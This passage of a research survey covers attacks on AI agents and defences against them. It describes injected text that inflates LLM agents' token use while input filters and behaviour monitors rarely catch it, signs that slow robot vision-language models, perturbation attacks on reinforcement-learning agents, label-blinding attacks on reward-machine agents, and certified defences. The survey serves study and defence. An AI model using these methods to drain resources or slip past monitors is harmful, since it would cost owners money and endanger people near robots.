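Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Max Tokens*, tested an attacker who controls the server for one of the agent's tools. Across six language models and two sets of tasks, the attack multiplied the output per request by 65 to 658. In one case, the average rose from 260 tokens to 81,830, while the model still solved 96.2% of the tasks, compared with 98.1% without the attack. Energy use was multiplied by 100 to 560. The attack also occupied 35% to 74% of the memory set aside for text in progress, which left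 less for other users.

Since the answer is still correct, the user may not notice the attack until the bill arrives. Zhou and colleagues found that input filters and monitors of the agent's behaviour rarely caught it. *OverThink* (2025) reports a similar problem with reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before they answer. Text from an untrusted source made them produce up to 46 times as much reasoning on one set of questions, and up to 12.7 times as much in coding agents. The usual defences were largely ineffective.

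For a robot, the delay is more serious than the bill. In *Overthink-Triggered Slowdown Attacks on LVLM-Based Robotic Systems*, Han, Wu and Chen (2026) studied models that interpret camera images and decide what a robot should do. Their attacker can only place readable text where the camera will see it. The strongest text made a model take 6.96 times as long to respond, and text printed on a physical sign made responses take up to 4.74 times as long. With a 4.74-fold slowdown, a cart that moves at two metres a second and normally decides in one second would travel about 9.5 metres before reacting, instead of two. The attack is one of the best examples of Nodari's asymmetry because it requires neither the network's weights nor access to its software.

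The size of the effect in everyday use is less certain. Zhou and colleagues ran their tests on a simulator, and *Clawdrain* (2026) notes that there is little evidence from deployed systems about attacks delivered through third-party add-on instructions. Models also waste computation without an attacker. *Inducing Overthink* (2026) cites earlier work in which reasoning models reasoned in loops when a question lacked an essential premise.

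An owner can limit what an attack costs by setting a fixed token budget. *Bounded Autonomy* (Chen, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) puts a trusted program between the language model and its tools. The program allots tokens to each part of a task and keeps a shared reserve for recovery attempts when an allotment runs out. Without these budgets, an agent used 179,000 tokens per task normally and 913,000 when a tool returned huge amounts of useless text. With the budgets, it used between 201,000 and 219,000 under the same attack. The budgets barely affected normal use, where the success rate was 76% with or without them.

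Another attack repeatedly added useless text to the agent's context. The budgets saved 22.5% of the tokens at the highest intensity, but the agent completed only 43% of its tasks, compared with 57% without budgets. A strict limit can thus turn an attack that wastes money into one that keeps the agent from finishing tasks, and the owner has to decide which loss is worse.

### The price of a tougher policy

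The owner can also use adversarial training, which puts an attacker between the environment and the agent during learning so that the policy learns to do well under attack. This takes more computing because the trainer has to search for a harmful change before each update. A search of ten gradient steps, for example, adds about ten passes through the network.

A larger cost can appear after training, when nobody is attacking. Li, Lv and colleagues (2025), in *On the Tension Between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization*, trained simulated robots in the ordinary way and against the strongest attacker they could compute. Each cell in the table gives the return without an attack, followed by the lowest return under six kinds of disturbance, one of them random noise:

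| Robot | Ordinary training | Strongest attacker in training | New method, BARPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,081 / 79 | 2,101 / 1,001 | 3,684 / 1,340 |
| Walker2d | 4,662 / 336 | 2,095 / 1,270 | 4,732 / 2,699 |
| HalfCheetah | 5,048 / −213 | 1,412 / 1,079 | 4,837 / 3,181 |
| Ant | 5,381 / −3,107 | 1,709 / 1,648 | 5,024 / 2,825 |

Training against the strongest attacker cost the robots between 32% and 72% of their normal return. Whether the protection is worth this depends on how often an attack comes. Let N₀ and W₀ be the ordinary robot's returns without and under attack, and N₁ and W₁ those of the tougher robot. If a share q of episodes comes under attack, the two robots earn the same on average when

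q = (N₀ − N₁) / [(N₀ − N₁) + (W₁ − W₀)].

This gives 52% for Hopper, 73% for Walker2d, 74% for HalfCheetah and 44% for Ant. An owner who expects fewer attacks than that would get more reward from the unprotected robot, because the protection lowers reward even when nobody is attacking. But the calculation counts only reward, and a single accident that the reward function leaves out could justify the protection at a much lower rate of attack.

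Li and colleagues attribute most of this loss of reward to the training process. Under their restriction on the attacker, the ordinary optimal policy is also the best one under attack. But a very strong attacker during training makes most changes to the policy look bad, so learning gets stuck at policies that are hard to disturb and earn little. In a two-state example, training got stuck this way from about a third of the starting policies.

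BARPO combines ordinary training with training against a milder attacker, which tries to change the agent's actions as much as possible without regard to the return. On Hopper and Walker2d, the resulting agents got higher returns than ordinarily trained ones even without an attack. On HalfCheetah and Ant, the break-even rate of attack falls to about 6%. Much of the defender's loss therefore seems avoidable, at least on these four tasks and for changes of the size used in training.

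Protected agents can still fail when the changes are larger than those they were trained to resist. Tekgul and colleagues tested Pong agents trained with Zhang and colleagues' method to resist changes of up to 1/255, or about 0.004. The agents still got a perfect score under every attack with ε = 0.01, but at ε = 0.02 their average score fell to between −14.6 and −21. The attacker only had to raise ε, while training with a larger limit had produced poor agents. A protected Freeway agent held up better, but it scored 30 instead of 34 without an attack, and about 21 at ε = 0.05.

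### When the attack needs constant access

Most of the attacks in this area that need few resources assume that the attacker can write to the victim's inputs. An attacker with that access may not need a clever method. Tekgul and colleagues point out that an attacker who could rewrite the agent's memory would have no reason to compute small perturbations, since simply overwriting the memory would ruin the agent. Likewise, someone who controls a camera feed can turn it black. Stand-in models and universal patterns are worth the effort mainly to an attacker who wants to stay hidden.

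Gaining and keeping access may take the attacker the most effort. Nodari's attacks tamper with the event labels that a reward-machine agent receives, and depend on an opening such as a separate server that detects events and reports them over a network. If the server cryptographically signs each message, the agent can reject altered labels with little overhead and no loss of normal return. The same measure would stop an eavesdropper from altering camera images on their way to a server. It would not stop attacks that use a jammer, a printed sign or a hostile driver, because these attacks don't require forging a message.

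Attacks on a trained agent also have to continue for as long as the attacker wants the harm to last. To lower a Pong agent's score, the attacker must alter several screens a second in every game, and the agent plays normally again as soon as the attacker's access ends. If the owner can find and close the opening within an hour, the attacker gets at most an hour of bad play after days of eavesdropping.

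The balance shifts in the attacker's favor when a short disturbance does permanent damage. The tilting robot in the previous section fell over after 13 missing commands, and a robot that breaks in the fall stays out of service after the jamming stops. Poisoned training data can also keep doing harm without further access by the attacker, although Nodari expects training systems to be harder to break into.

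## Random noise compared with chosen disturbances

An attacker can add random noise to an agent's observations without knowing anything about the agent or spending time on computation. Researchers use this noise as the baseline for other attacks. An attacker gains from choosing a disturbance only if it lowers the agent's return more than noise of the same size does. The possible gain depends largely on how many inputs the agent has.

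### How the gap grows with the number of inputs

Suppose an agent rates an action with a linear score, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_d·x_d, where the x's are its d inputs and the w's are fixed weights. An attacker who may change each input by at most e does the most harm by moving every input by e in the direction that lowers the score, as in the fast gradient sign method. The total shift is

e(|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |w_d|) = e‖w‖₁,

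where ‖w‖₁ is the L1 norm of the weights.

Now replace the attacker with noise that changes each input by an independent random amount, spread uniformly between −e and e. Each amount has a variance of e²/3. The variances of independent terms add up, so the standard deviation of the shift in the score is

e√(w₁² + w₂² + … + w_d²) / √3 = e‖w‖₂ / √3.

The noise raises some terms and lowers others, so most of its effect cancels out. The attacker's shift is larger by a factor of √3 × ‖w‖₁/‖w‖₂. This factor is √(3d) when all weights are equal and √3, or about 1.7, when only one weight is nonzero.

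If the limit instead applies to the L2 size of the whole change, the attacker can concentrate on the inputs with large weights and shift the score by the L2 limit times ‖w‖₂. Noise of the same L2 size points in a random direction, so its typical shift is smaller by a factor of √d, whatever the weights are.

| Inputs | Weights | Attacker's advantage, same limit on each input | Attacker's advantage, same L2 size |
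|---|---|---|---|
| 28,224 (four 84 × 84 screens) | Equal | 291 | 168 |
| 28,224 | Only one not zero | 1.7 | 168 |
| 111 (the Ant robot) | Equal | 18 | 11 |
| 8 | Equal | 4.9 | 2.8 |

Real weights are neither all equal nor concentrated on one input. If the 28,224 weights follow a bell curve around zero, the factor in the third column is about 232.

Suppose the agent with 28,224 equally weighted inputs changes its action when the score falls by 1% of the attacker's maximum. For noise with the same limit, that is a drop of 2.9 standard deviations, which happens about once in 550 steps. If the action changes only when the score falls by 3% of the attacker's maximum, noise will practically never change it. With eight inputs, noise lowers the score by at least half of the attacker's maximum about once in 163 steps.

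This cancelling requires noise that is independent from one input to the next. If a flickering lamp brightens or darkens every pixel by the same random amount, the noise does not average out across pixels. When all the weights have the same sign, the attacker's advantage over the flicker is only 1.7, however many pixels there are. When the positive and negative weights balance, the flicker does not affect the score.

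Near a given input, the boundary between two of a neural network's answers may be almost flat, even though the network is not linear. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, prove that if the boundary is flat enough, random noise must have an L2 size about √d times that of the smallest answer-changing disturbance to change the answer, where d is the number of input values. For the networks they tested on photographs, √d is about 400. Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓp and Gaussian noise*, extend the analysis to other kinds of noise, including correlated noise and noise that affects only a few inputs.

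The 2016 paper also covers partly random disturbances, in which chance selects m directions and the attacker may combine only those. The smallest harmful change is then about √(d/m) times the unrestricted minimum. If m is 1% of d, the change must be ten times the minimum, which may still be too faint to see. A mostly random disturbance can therefore do much of the harm of a fully chosen one. On four image classifiers, with m between 1% and 100% of d, the average size of the smallest harmful change was within 10% of the formula's value. In one demonstration, a faint pattern of the words "NIPS", "SPAIN" and "2016" changed a network's answer to "pineapple".

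### What a sequence of decisions adds

An agent makes hundreds or thousands of decisions in an episode, whereas a classifier makes only one, and this can make both random noise and attacks more harmful. If noise changes the agent's action once in 550 steps on average, the probability of at least one wrong action in 1,000 steps is about 84%. In a task where any single mistake ruins the episode, noise would be almost as harmful as an attack.

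If the episode fails only after three wrong actions in a row, noise has about a one in 170,000 chance of causing this within 1,000 steps. An attacker who can change the action at every step still succeeds every time. The gap between noise and attack therefore depends on both the task and the network, and is widest where harm requires several errors in the right order.

An attacker can also choose when to act. In *Delving into Adversarial Attacks on Deep Policies*, Kos and Song (2017) altered the screen in Pong when the agent's own estimate of its future reward was high. About 120 of these alterations per game were very effective. About 125 alterations, one every tenth frame, did much less damage, although both attacks used the same gradient method.

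### The first experiments with noise

Kos and Song were also among the first to compare noise and attacks directly on an agent. Their Pong agent saw screens of 42 × 42 pixels with brightness from 0 to 1. Uniform noise of up to 0.02 per pixel had little effect on the score, while noise of up to 0.05 reduced it severely. The fast gradient sign method was effective with a change of only 0.001 per pixel. Noise therefore had to be more than 20 times as large to do comparable damage. The equal-weight formula gives a factor of 73 for the screen's 1,764 pixels.

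However, their noise ranged from zero up to the limit instead of being centred on zero, so it also brightened the whole screen by half the limit on average. Uniform brightening does not cancel out as independent noise does, so it may have caused some of the damage.

Later that year, Pattanaik, Liu and colleagues (2017) reported in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Attacks* that even a "naive" attack based on random noise was effective. On two small control tasks, balancing a pole on a cart and driving a car out of a valley, it lowered the reward more than the gradient method of Huang, Papernot and colleagues. A new gradient attack by Pattanaik, Liu and colleagues lowered it even further.

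The naive attack differs from plain noise because the attacker chooses among random changes. At each step, the attacker draws several changes, uses the victim's own Q values to work out how bad the resulting actions would be, and shows the victim the most harmful one.

Such a search works well when there are few inputs. If the score is linear with equal weights and the attacker keeps the best of 100 draws, that draw typically achieves 88% of the largest possible shift with the car's two inputs, 68% with the pole's four, and less than 1% with 28,224 inputs. The naive attack's success on these two tasks is therefore weak evidence about noise in general, and weaker still about agents that see images.

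Han, Hubczenko and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability in Autonomous Computer Network Defence*, wrote that the success of the naive attack, which adds random noise, was "contrary to our experimental findings". Their agent defended a simulated network of 100 computers by disconnecting infected machines and moving a critical server. It observed a list of 272 ones and zeros showing which machines were infected and which links were working. Han and colleagues tried random changes to this list in preliminary experiments but published no figures for them.

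The two papers disagree less than they seem to, because their experiments differed. Pattanaik and colleagues attacked trained agents with two or four inputs, using the worst of several random changes. Han and colleagues corrupted the observations of an agent with 272 inputs while it was still learning.

The network experiment includes one loose comparison between ordinary errors and chosen ones. Han and colleagues found that the results hardly changed as long as the system detected at least 75% of infections. In the strongest attack, the attacker could add up to two false alarms and hide up to two infections at each training step. Almost every such attack ended with the loss of the critical server. Missed infections are only one kind of error, but the comparison suggests that the agent could cope with many more accidental errors than deliberate ones.

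Inkawhich and colleagues pointed out that nobody had clearly established whether attacked agents failed because the disturbance was deliberately chosen or because any disturbance would have had that effect. When they added small uniform noise to the screens of ordinary Atari agents, the scores fell significantly. They suggest that the agents had adapted too closely to clean screens, since Atari images lack the noise and changes of lighting found in photographs. Training with noise made the agents more robust without a significant loss on clean screens. They then tested their eavesdropping attacks only on agents trained this way, a control that the earlier experiments lacked, so the damage could not be due to unfamiliar noise alone.

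The result is consistent with the dimension argument, which gives only the ratio between the noise and the chosen change needed to harm an agent. This ratio is large for agents with many inputs, but if a tiny chosen change is enough, moderate noise may be enough too. The PA-AD attack made an ordinary Pong agent lose every point with a change of 0.0002 per input. Multiplying that by 291 gives noise of about 0.06, or 15 of the 255 brightness levels in an ordinary image, which a poor camera could produce.

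Later papers also include random noise in their comparisons, among them the 2025 papers that introduced the STAR attack and the BARPO training method.

### Training on noise

Random noise is easy to generate, so training on it would be a convenient defence if tolerance of noise also protected agents against attacks. Kos and Song tested this by training their already trained Pong agent further with noise of up to 0.05 or 0.1 per pixel, then attacking it with the fast gradient sign method. With enough noise in the further training, the agent withstood the attack at some strengths. Retraining on the attack itself may have worked better, and it also helped against attacks stronger or weaker than the one used in training.

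Kos and Song call these results preliminary and warn that slower, more thorough attacks might still succeed. They also mapped which action the agent chose as they changed a single frame along the direction of the attack and along a random direction. Before retraining, small changes already led to different actions. Retraining on noise did not make the map smoother, and the regions for different actions seemed to become even more fragmented. The map covers only one frame, but it gives no sign that the agent had become stable under small changes in general.

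The noise-trained agents of Inkawhich and colleagues are further evidence against relying on this defence, since single-step gradient attacks still reduced their scores sharply.

A related experiment used real attacks at random times. Behzadan and Munir (2017), in *Whatever Does Not Kill Deep Reinforcement Learning, Makes It Stronger*, trained agents to play Pong and Breakout well, then altered their screens as training continued. Each screen had a fixed probability of being attacked, and an attack changed each pixel by up to 0.004. At probabilities of 20% and 40%, the agents' scores fell for a while and then recovered. At 80% and 100%, they did not recover during the experiment.

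The recovered agents played almost as well as the originals on clean screens and better than the originals when every screen was attacked. Only the timing of the changes was random, so this result supports training on attacks rather than on noise. In the same experiment, Behzadan and Munir compared two ways for an agent to explore. One occasionally takes a random action, and the other, called NoisyNet, adds random noise to the network's weights. The NoisyNet agents did worse in every test in which a trained agent was attacked, so randomness inside the network did not replace practice against harmful inputs. Behzadan and Munir suggest that the NoisyNet agents recovered too quickly and so met fewer altered screens, but they had not tested this explanation.

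### Randomised smoothing

Training on noise doesn't guarantee robustness to attack, because an agent can choose correctly on 99% of noisy copies of a screen and still fail on one particular copy. Random noise rarely produces that copy, but an attacker searches for it. Randomised smoothing addresses this by running the deployed network on many noisy copies of each input and taking a vote among the outputs.

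Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, developed the strongest form of this guarantee for image classifiers. For an agent, the method would work as follows. The system makes many copies of an observation and adds independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every input of each copy. The network picks an action for each copy, and the agent takes the most common one. Let p_A be the probability of that action under the noise, and p_B the probability of the runner-up. No change to the observation with an L2 size below

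R = (σ/2) × [Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)]

can alter the result of the vote. Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. For example, Φ⁻¹(0.9) is 1.28, because a standard normal variable falls below 1.28 with probability 0.9.

With two actions, σ = 0.5 and p_A = 0.9, the radius R is 0.64. R rises to 1.16 if p_A is 0.99 and falls to 0.13 if p_A is 0.6.

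The proof considers what an attacker's change does to the cloud of noisy copies. It moves the whole cloud a short distance, and most of the new cloud overlaps with the old one. Cohen and colleagues then ask which network, among all those that give action A with probability p_A on the old cloud, would give it least often on the new one. With two actions, the worst case is a network with a flat boundary at right angles to the attacker's change. Its probability of choosing A after a change of L2 size s is

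Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − s/σ).

In the first example, a change of size 0.4 lowers this probability from 90% to 68% at worst, so A still wins the vote. A change of size 0.64 could lower it to 50%. The result holds for any network design, and no larger radius can be guaranteed without more information about the network.

But the guarantee is small compared with the noise used to obtain it. An L2 change of 0.64 spread evenly over 28,224 inputs is 0.0038 per input, or about one brightness level. The noise had a standard deviation of 0.5 per input, about 130 times as much. This is the dimension argument in reverse. If an agent tolerates independent noise of a given size on every input, the guarantee against an evenly spread attack is smaller per input by a factor of roughly √d.

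Larger noise gives a larger radius but makes images harder to recognise. Cohen and colleagues measured this on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. Certified accuracy is the share of images that the smoothed classifier gets right under every change up to the given L2 size:

| L2 size of the change | Best σ | Certified accuracy | Accuracy without an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 49% | 67% |
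| 1 | 0.5 | 37% | 57% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 19% | 57% |
| 3 | 1 | 12% | 44% |

According to *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022), several studies point to an inherent trade-off between accuracy and robustness in smoothed models.

Another drawback is the large number of noisy copies needed. For a large neural network, the probabilities have to be estimated by sampling, so the radius holds only with a chosen level of confidence. If 1,000 noisy copies all lead to the same action, the owner can be 99.9% sure that p_A is at least 0.993, which gives a radius of 1.23 when σ is 0.5. Doubling that radius with the same noise would take about 16 million copies, all in agreement, which would take too long for an agent that has to act many times a second.

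The guarantee also applies only to the smoothed system. If the owner measures a network's tolerance to noise but then runs the network without the added noise and the vote, the formula no longer holds.

### Guarantees for whole episodes

A guarantee for each action can prove that an attack will not change an agent's return, but only if it holds at every step. If the vote is close at a single step, the attacker may be able to change that action, which can change everything after it. *Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Levine and Feizi, 2021) therefore gives a guarantee for the total reward that can hold even if some actions change.

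Their agent adds fresh Gaussian noise to each new observation and acts on the result. It doesn't take a vote over several noisy copies, so it needs no extra passes through the network. The attacker has a budget B for the whole episode, and the square root of the sum of the squared L2 norms of all its changes can't exceed B. The attacker can use the whole budget on one frame or spread it over many.

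The guarantee for classifiers does not carry over directly, because an attacker can react to what the agent does. The agent's first action may reveal something about the noise it added to the first observation, and the attacker can use this to choose the second change. The altered observations then no longer form a shifted Gaussian cloud, which the original proof requires. Kumar and colleagues prove that this extra information does not improve the attacker's worst case. Their bound is the same as for an attacker who spends the whole budget on a single input at the first step. If the agent reaches some total reward with probability p when nobody attacks, it reaches that reward under attack with probability at least

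Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − B/σ).

For example, an agent that wins 90% of its games without an attack will win at least 78% under attack if B is half of σ, 61% if B equals σ, and 24% if B is twice σ. For tasks with many possible scores, Kumar and colleagues apply the bound to each score threshold and combine the results into a lower bound on the average.

The proof assumes nothing about the policy or the environment except that each episode ends after a finite number of steps. Kumar and colleagues also constructed a one-step game in which an attacker does exactly as much damage as the bound allows, so a tighter bound would require more assumptions about the task.

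Kumar and colleagues tested the method on the cart-pole and mountain-car tasks and the Atari games Pong and Freeway, adding noise during both training and use. They estimated each smoothed agent's reward from 10,000 episodes. For cart-pole and Pong, the guaranteed average reward was higher than the average an undefended agent earned under their attack. The smoothed agents earned much more under attack than the guaranteed minimum. The researchers could not tell whether the guarantee was too low for these tasks or their attack was too weak, since smoothed agents are difficult to attack well.

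The Pong result is for a game that ends after one point, usually about 100 steps. In a full game, the guarantees did not grow with the length of the game, so the same budget had to cover many more steps. Even in the short game, an attacker with B = σ who changes all the pixels of 100 screens equally can change each pixel by only σ/840. With σ = 0.2, that is 0.00024, close to the 0.0002 that PA-AD needed against the ordinary Pong agent. The guarantee is therefore useful against the faintest attacks in a short game, but an attacker who makes the same change at every step of a longer game will exceed the budget.

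*CROP* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2021) limits the attacker at each step instead of over the whole episode. For agents that choose actions by their Q values, it averages each Q value over noisy copies of the observation and computes a radius within which disturbances cannot change the best action. It uses the formula of Cohen and colleagues, but replaces the probabilities with each averaged Q value's position between the lowest and highest values the network can produce.

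The radius depends strongly on this range. If the two best actions have averaged values of 6 and 5 and σ is 0.5, the radius is 0.063 when values can range from 0 to 10, but 0.023 when they can range from 0 to 100. Since the true range is unknown, Wu and colleagues estimate it from a large sample of states and clip values outside it. More noise makes the averaged values smoother but also brings them closer together, so the best σ differs between tasks.

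CROP also gives lower bounds on the total reward. The first relies on adding noise throughout an episode, which makes the average return change only gradually with the attacker's changes. If the episode has 100 steps and the attacker's changes are limited to 0.01σ per step, the average return can fall by at most 8% of the range between the lowest and highest possible returns. With a limit of 0.1σ, it can fall by up to 80% of that range, so the guarantee is very weak. The calculation treats the attacker's changes as a list fixed in advance, so by the argument of Kumar and colleagues it does not cover an attacker who reacts to the agent's noise. A second bound avoids this problem by smoothing each state separately and searching for the lowest return that the permitted changes could cause.

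Wu and colleagues applied CROP to nine training methods, most of them designed to resist attacks, in Pong, Freeway, a motorway simulator and the cart-pole task. No method was best in all four. They report that the guaranteed returns were often close to the returns under actual attacks, so in those cases neither the proof nor the attack could be improved much. In Pong, the radius within which the action was safe rose and fell in a regular cycle, which fits the earlier finding that only some moments of the game matter.

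All these guarantees, as calculated here, cover only changes with a small L2 size. Researchers have worked on smoothing methods for other sets of changes, but Cohen and colleagues prove that ordinary Gaussian noise by itself cannot guarantee anything more. Replacing a mid-grey screen of 84 × 84 pixels with zeros is a change of L2 size 42, which is also the typical size of Gaussian noise with σ = 0.5 on that screen. An agent trained on such noise may handle it well but still fail when the screen goes black.

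## One experiment read as an attack and as noise

The dimension argument explains why noise and attacks differ so much for agents that observe thousands of numbers. Nodari's experiments disturb a much coarser signal, the event labels that track a reward-machine agent's progress through its task. A label either arrives or it doesn't, so an attacker cannot spread the harm over many tiny changes. Nodari removed labels both at random and according to a plan, and treated the random removals as both the crudest possible attack and ordinary noise in the environment.

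### How a lost label misleads an agent

Simple Cookie World, the smallest example in Nodari's thesis, has two rooms joined by a hallway. When the agent presses a button in one room, a cookie appears in the other. Eating the cookie earns a reward of 1, and every step before that carries a penalty of 0.1, except the step that presses the button. The agent can see only the room it is in.

The reward machine for this task has three states: u₀ before the agent presses the button, u₁ while the cookie is waiting, and u₂ after the agent has eaten it. At each step t, the labelling function outputs a set of labels σₜ, which may be empty, and the machine moves to

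uₜ₊₁ = δ(uₜ, σₜ),

where δ is a fixed table of rules. The label "button pressed" moves the machine from u₀ to u₁, and "cookie eaten" moves it from u₁ to u₂.

The machine is the agent's memory. The hallway looks the same before and after the button press, so only the machine's state shows whether the agent should head for the button or the cookie. The training method, Q-learning with reward machines, learns a separate set of Q values for each machine state. If the machine is in the wrong state, the agent therefore follows the policy for a different stage of the task.

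If the label "button pressed" is lost, the cookie appears but the machine stays in u₀, and the agent keeps going back to the button. If a false label arrives before the agent presses the button, the machine moves to u₁ and the agent heads for a cookie that does not exist. Nothing in that stage of the task sends the agent back to the button, so it never reaches a cookie.

Nodari calls a reward machine perfect if its state and the current observation together predict the next observation and reward as well as the whole history would. With a perfect machine, an optimal policy based on the observation and the machine's state is also optimal for the original task. But a machine is perfect only for a particular labelling function, so this guarantee no longer holds once an attacker or noise alters the labels.

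Nodari distinguishes two ways to alter the set of labels σ. In a hallucination attack, the attacker may replace σ with any other set of labels. A blinding attack is the special case in which the attacker may only remove labels from σ.

Removing a label can cause a false transition, just as forging one can, if the machine draws conclusions from missing labels. Nodari says that blinding can only stop the machine from making transitions, but the machine for a larger version of Cookie World is an exception. In that version, the cookie appears at random in room 0 or room 2. If the agent enters room 2 and the only label is "room 2", the machine concludes that the cookie must be in room 0. An attacker who removes "cookie" from the pair "room 2, cookie" therefore causes a false transition, because the cookie is actually in room 2.

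### What to remove, and when

The simplest attack is random blinding. At each step, with a fixed probability, the attacker replaces the set of labels with a smaller subset chosen at random. This requires no knowledge of the agent.

In Nodari's planned attack, the attacker watches some ordinary episodes and ranks the possible targets by three rules of thumb. A good target appears in as many episodes as possible, appears early, and appears rarely overall. The first rule has priority over the others. Nodari used these rules because searching for the most damaging sequence of removals would take too much computation and too much knowledge of the victim.

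Event-blinding targets a label or set of labels, while edge-blinding targets a transition of the machine, such as the one from u₀ to u₁. In edge-blinding, the attacker removes labels only when they would trigger that transition. This takes fewer removals, but the attacker has to know the machine's current state, so Nodari classifies edge-blinding as a grey-box attack. A variant called state-blinding targets every transition into a chosen state.

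The attacker also needs a timing strategy, and Nodari tested three:

- All instances: the attacker removes the target every time it appears.
- First stream: the attacker removes the first unbroken run of the target and then stops.
- Triggered stream: each time a run of the target begins, the attacker strikes with a probability of 30%, 40% or 50%, removes that run, and then stops.

### Three worlds and one surviving agent

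Nodari tested the attacks in three grid worlds that share a map of a hallway and three rooms. The agent sees only the room it is in, and each move has a 10% chance of a random outcome.

| World | Task | Average steps without disturbance |
|---|---|---|
| Cookie World | Press a button, then find and eat a cookie in one of two rooms | 35.8 |
| Keys World | Find two keys, carry them one at a time, open two doors and reach a goal | 65.0 |
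| Symbol World | Read an instruction, then collect the right symbol from the right room | 18.6 |

For each world, Nodari trained ten regular agents and ten with reward shaping, which adds small rewards for progress through the machine without changing which policies are optimal. Each agent then played 1,000 episodes of up to 500 steps under every condition. Without disturbance, all the agents in the final comparison succeeded in every episode.

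Nine of the ten regular Keys World agents were left out of that comparison. In some hallway cells, most of them had learned to walk into a wall and wait for a random move to carry them away. During training, such moves came from the world's own 10% chance and from a further 10% of actions that the training method picked at random to explore. The agents had come to rely on this randomness and failed when testing removed the exploratory actions. The average success rate in the first undisturbed test was only 30%.

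Nodari discarded them and kept the one regular agent that had learned an optimal policy. All results for regular agents in Keys World therefore come from that one agent.

### Random removals and random forgeries

The table shows how often the regular agents failed when random blinding or random hallucination affected 10% or 50% of steps:

| World | Blinding, 10% | Blinding, 50% | Hallucination, 10% | Hallucination, 50% |
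|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cookie World | 1.5% | 11.7% | 15.8% | 54.8% |
| Keys World (one agent) | 10.3% | 59.1% | 18.5% | 80.9% |
| Symbol World | 0% | 0% | 0.7% | 7.1% |

Interpreted as the results of an attack, these figures set a minimum that any planned attack ought to beat. They also show how well the agents cope with noise from an unreliable event detector, where the kind of error matters a great deal. In Cookie World, 10% false labels did more harm than 50% missing labels.

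In Symbol World, missing labels can be harmless because the instruction appears among the labels at every step the agent spends in the room where it is posted. An agent that misses it once can read it at the next step. When each reading fails half the time, the chance of missing ten in a row is about one in 1,000. A false instruction, however, can mislead the agent even if it appears only once. Every failure under random hallucination came from collecting a wrong symbol, never from running out of time, and failed episodes took about as many steps as successful ones. Nodari concludes that a false label at the wrong moment had given these agents a different task, which they then carried out competently.

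Keys World was the most fragile, possibly because its machine also infers facts from missing labels. If the agent enters room 2 and receives no "key" label, the machine infers that both keys are in room 0. In Cookie World, an agent can start afresh by pressing the button again to get a new cookie, but Keys World has no equivalent.

Failure rates also don't measure delay. When blinding disturbed half the label sets, the Keys World agent took 110 steps on average when it succeeded, up from 65. Nodari trained the agents with a discount factor of 0.9, so delaying a reward by 45 steps leaves it with less than 1% of its value.

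### Planned removals at the same rate

Some planned attacks did far more damage than random blinding. In Symbol World, the first-stream version of event-blinding altered 54% of the label sets and made the regular agents fail in 39.5% of episodes, while random blinding at 50% caused no failures. With all-instances timing, event-blinding made the agents fail in 70% of episodes, but this can't be fairly compared with random blinding at 50% because the attacker altered 99% of the label sets.

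The next table sets this and five other planned attacks, all with first-stream timing, beside random blinding at the nearest rates Nodari tested on the same agents:

| Agents | Planned attack | Tampering rate | Failures | Failures under random blinding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symbol World, regular | Event-blinding | 54% | 39.5% | 0% at a rate of 50% |
| Keys World, regular (one agent) | Edge-blinding | 0.19% | 66.4% | 0.8% at a rate of 1% |
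| Keys World, shaped | Edge-blinding | 0.82% | 4.3% | 1.2% at a rate of 1% |
| Keys World, shaped | Event-blinding | 5% | 0% | 5.4% at a rate of 5% |
| Cookie World, regular | Edge-blinding | 2.7% | 0% | 0.2% at 1%, 0.8% at 5% |
| Cookie World, shaped | Event-blinding | 16% | 0.5% | 1.6% at 10%, 3.5% at 20% |

In Keys World, the planned attack produced a 66.4% failure rate and caused about 80 times as many failures as random blinding at 1%. Comparing tampering rates exaggerates the contrast a little, because an agent that fails stays in the world for all 500 steps, which lowers the share of altered labels. The number of label sets altered per episode avoids this problem, and it is similar for both. At a tampering rate of 0.19%, the attacker altered fewer than one set per episode on average, while random blinding altered about 0.7.

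This result comes from one agent, though. Its failure rate was exactly 66.4% for all three trigger probabilities and all four matching versions of state-blinding. Separate runs of 1,000 episodes would normally differ by a percentage point or two, so these runs probably shared the same random layouts, and their agreement adds little evidence. The ten agents trained with reward shaping failed in only 4.3% of episodes under the same attack. That is still about four times their failure rate under random blinding, but the difference between the two kinds of agent is much larger, at about 15 times.

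In the last three rows, the planned attack did less harm than random removals. Nodari explains the result for edge-blinding in Cookie World. The attacker, following its rules of thumb, hides the first button press and then stops, so the agent walks away, comes back, presses again and continues as normal. Random blinding could happen at any point in the episode, including when the agent learns where the cookie is.

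This kind of attack is therefore a poor way to estimate the worst case. Nodari also gave each attack an impact score, which rises with the failure rate and falls with the tampering rate. In Keys World, random blinding at 50% scored 0.384 against the regular agent, while the best event-blinding attack scored 0.363.

The edge-blinding attacker in Cookie World was much more effective when it hid every button press instead of the first few, and all the regular and shaped agents then failed in every episode. The tampering rates were high (73% and 93%) partly because the attack succeeded. The agent kept pressing the button, and the attacker had to remove the same label each time.

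A broken button sensor, which is an ordinary fault, would have exactly the same effect without an attacker. An engineer who tested these agents only with random blinding would have seen 88% of episodes succeed even with half the label sets disturbed, and would not have learned that one broken sensor could stop every agent. In Symbol World, the equivalent attack caused failures in only about 11% of episodes because it hid one of nine possible instructions.

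The event-blinding attacks instead removed the label for an empty room, such as the hallway, in every world. In Keys World, this trapped the regular agent in the hallway for all 500 steps. Even the first-stream attack never ended there, because the same label kept recurring. In Cookie World, the first-stream attack produced an average failure rate of 70.00% across ten agents. The most likely explanation is that seven agents failed every time and three never did, although none of the ten had failed without disturbance.

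### An agent that keeps a belief

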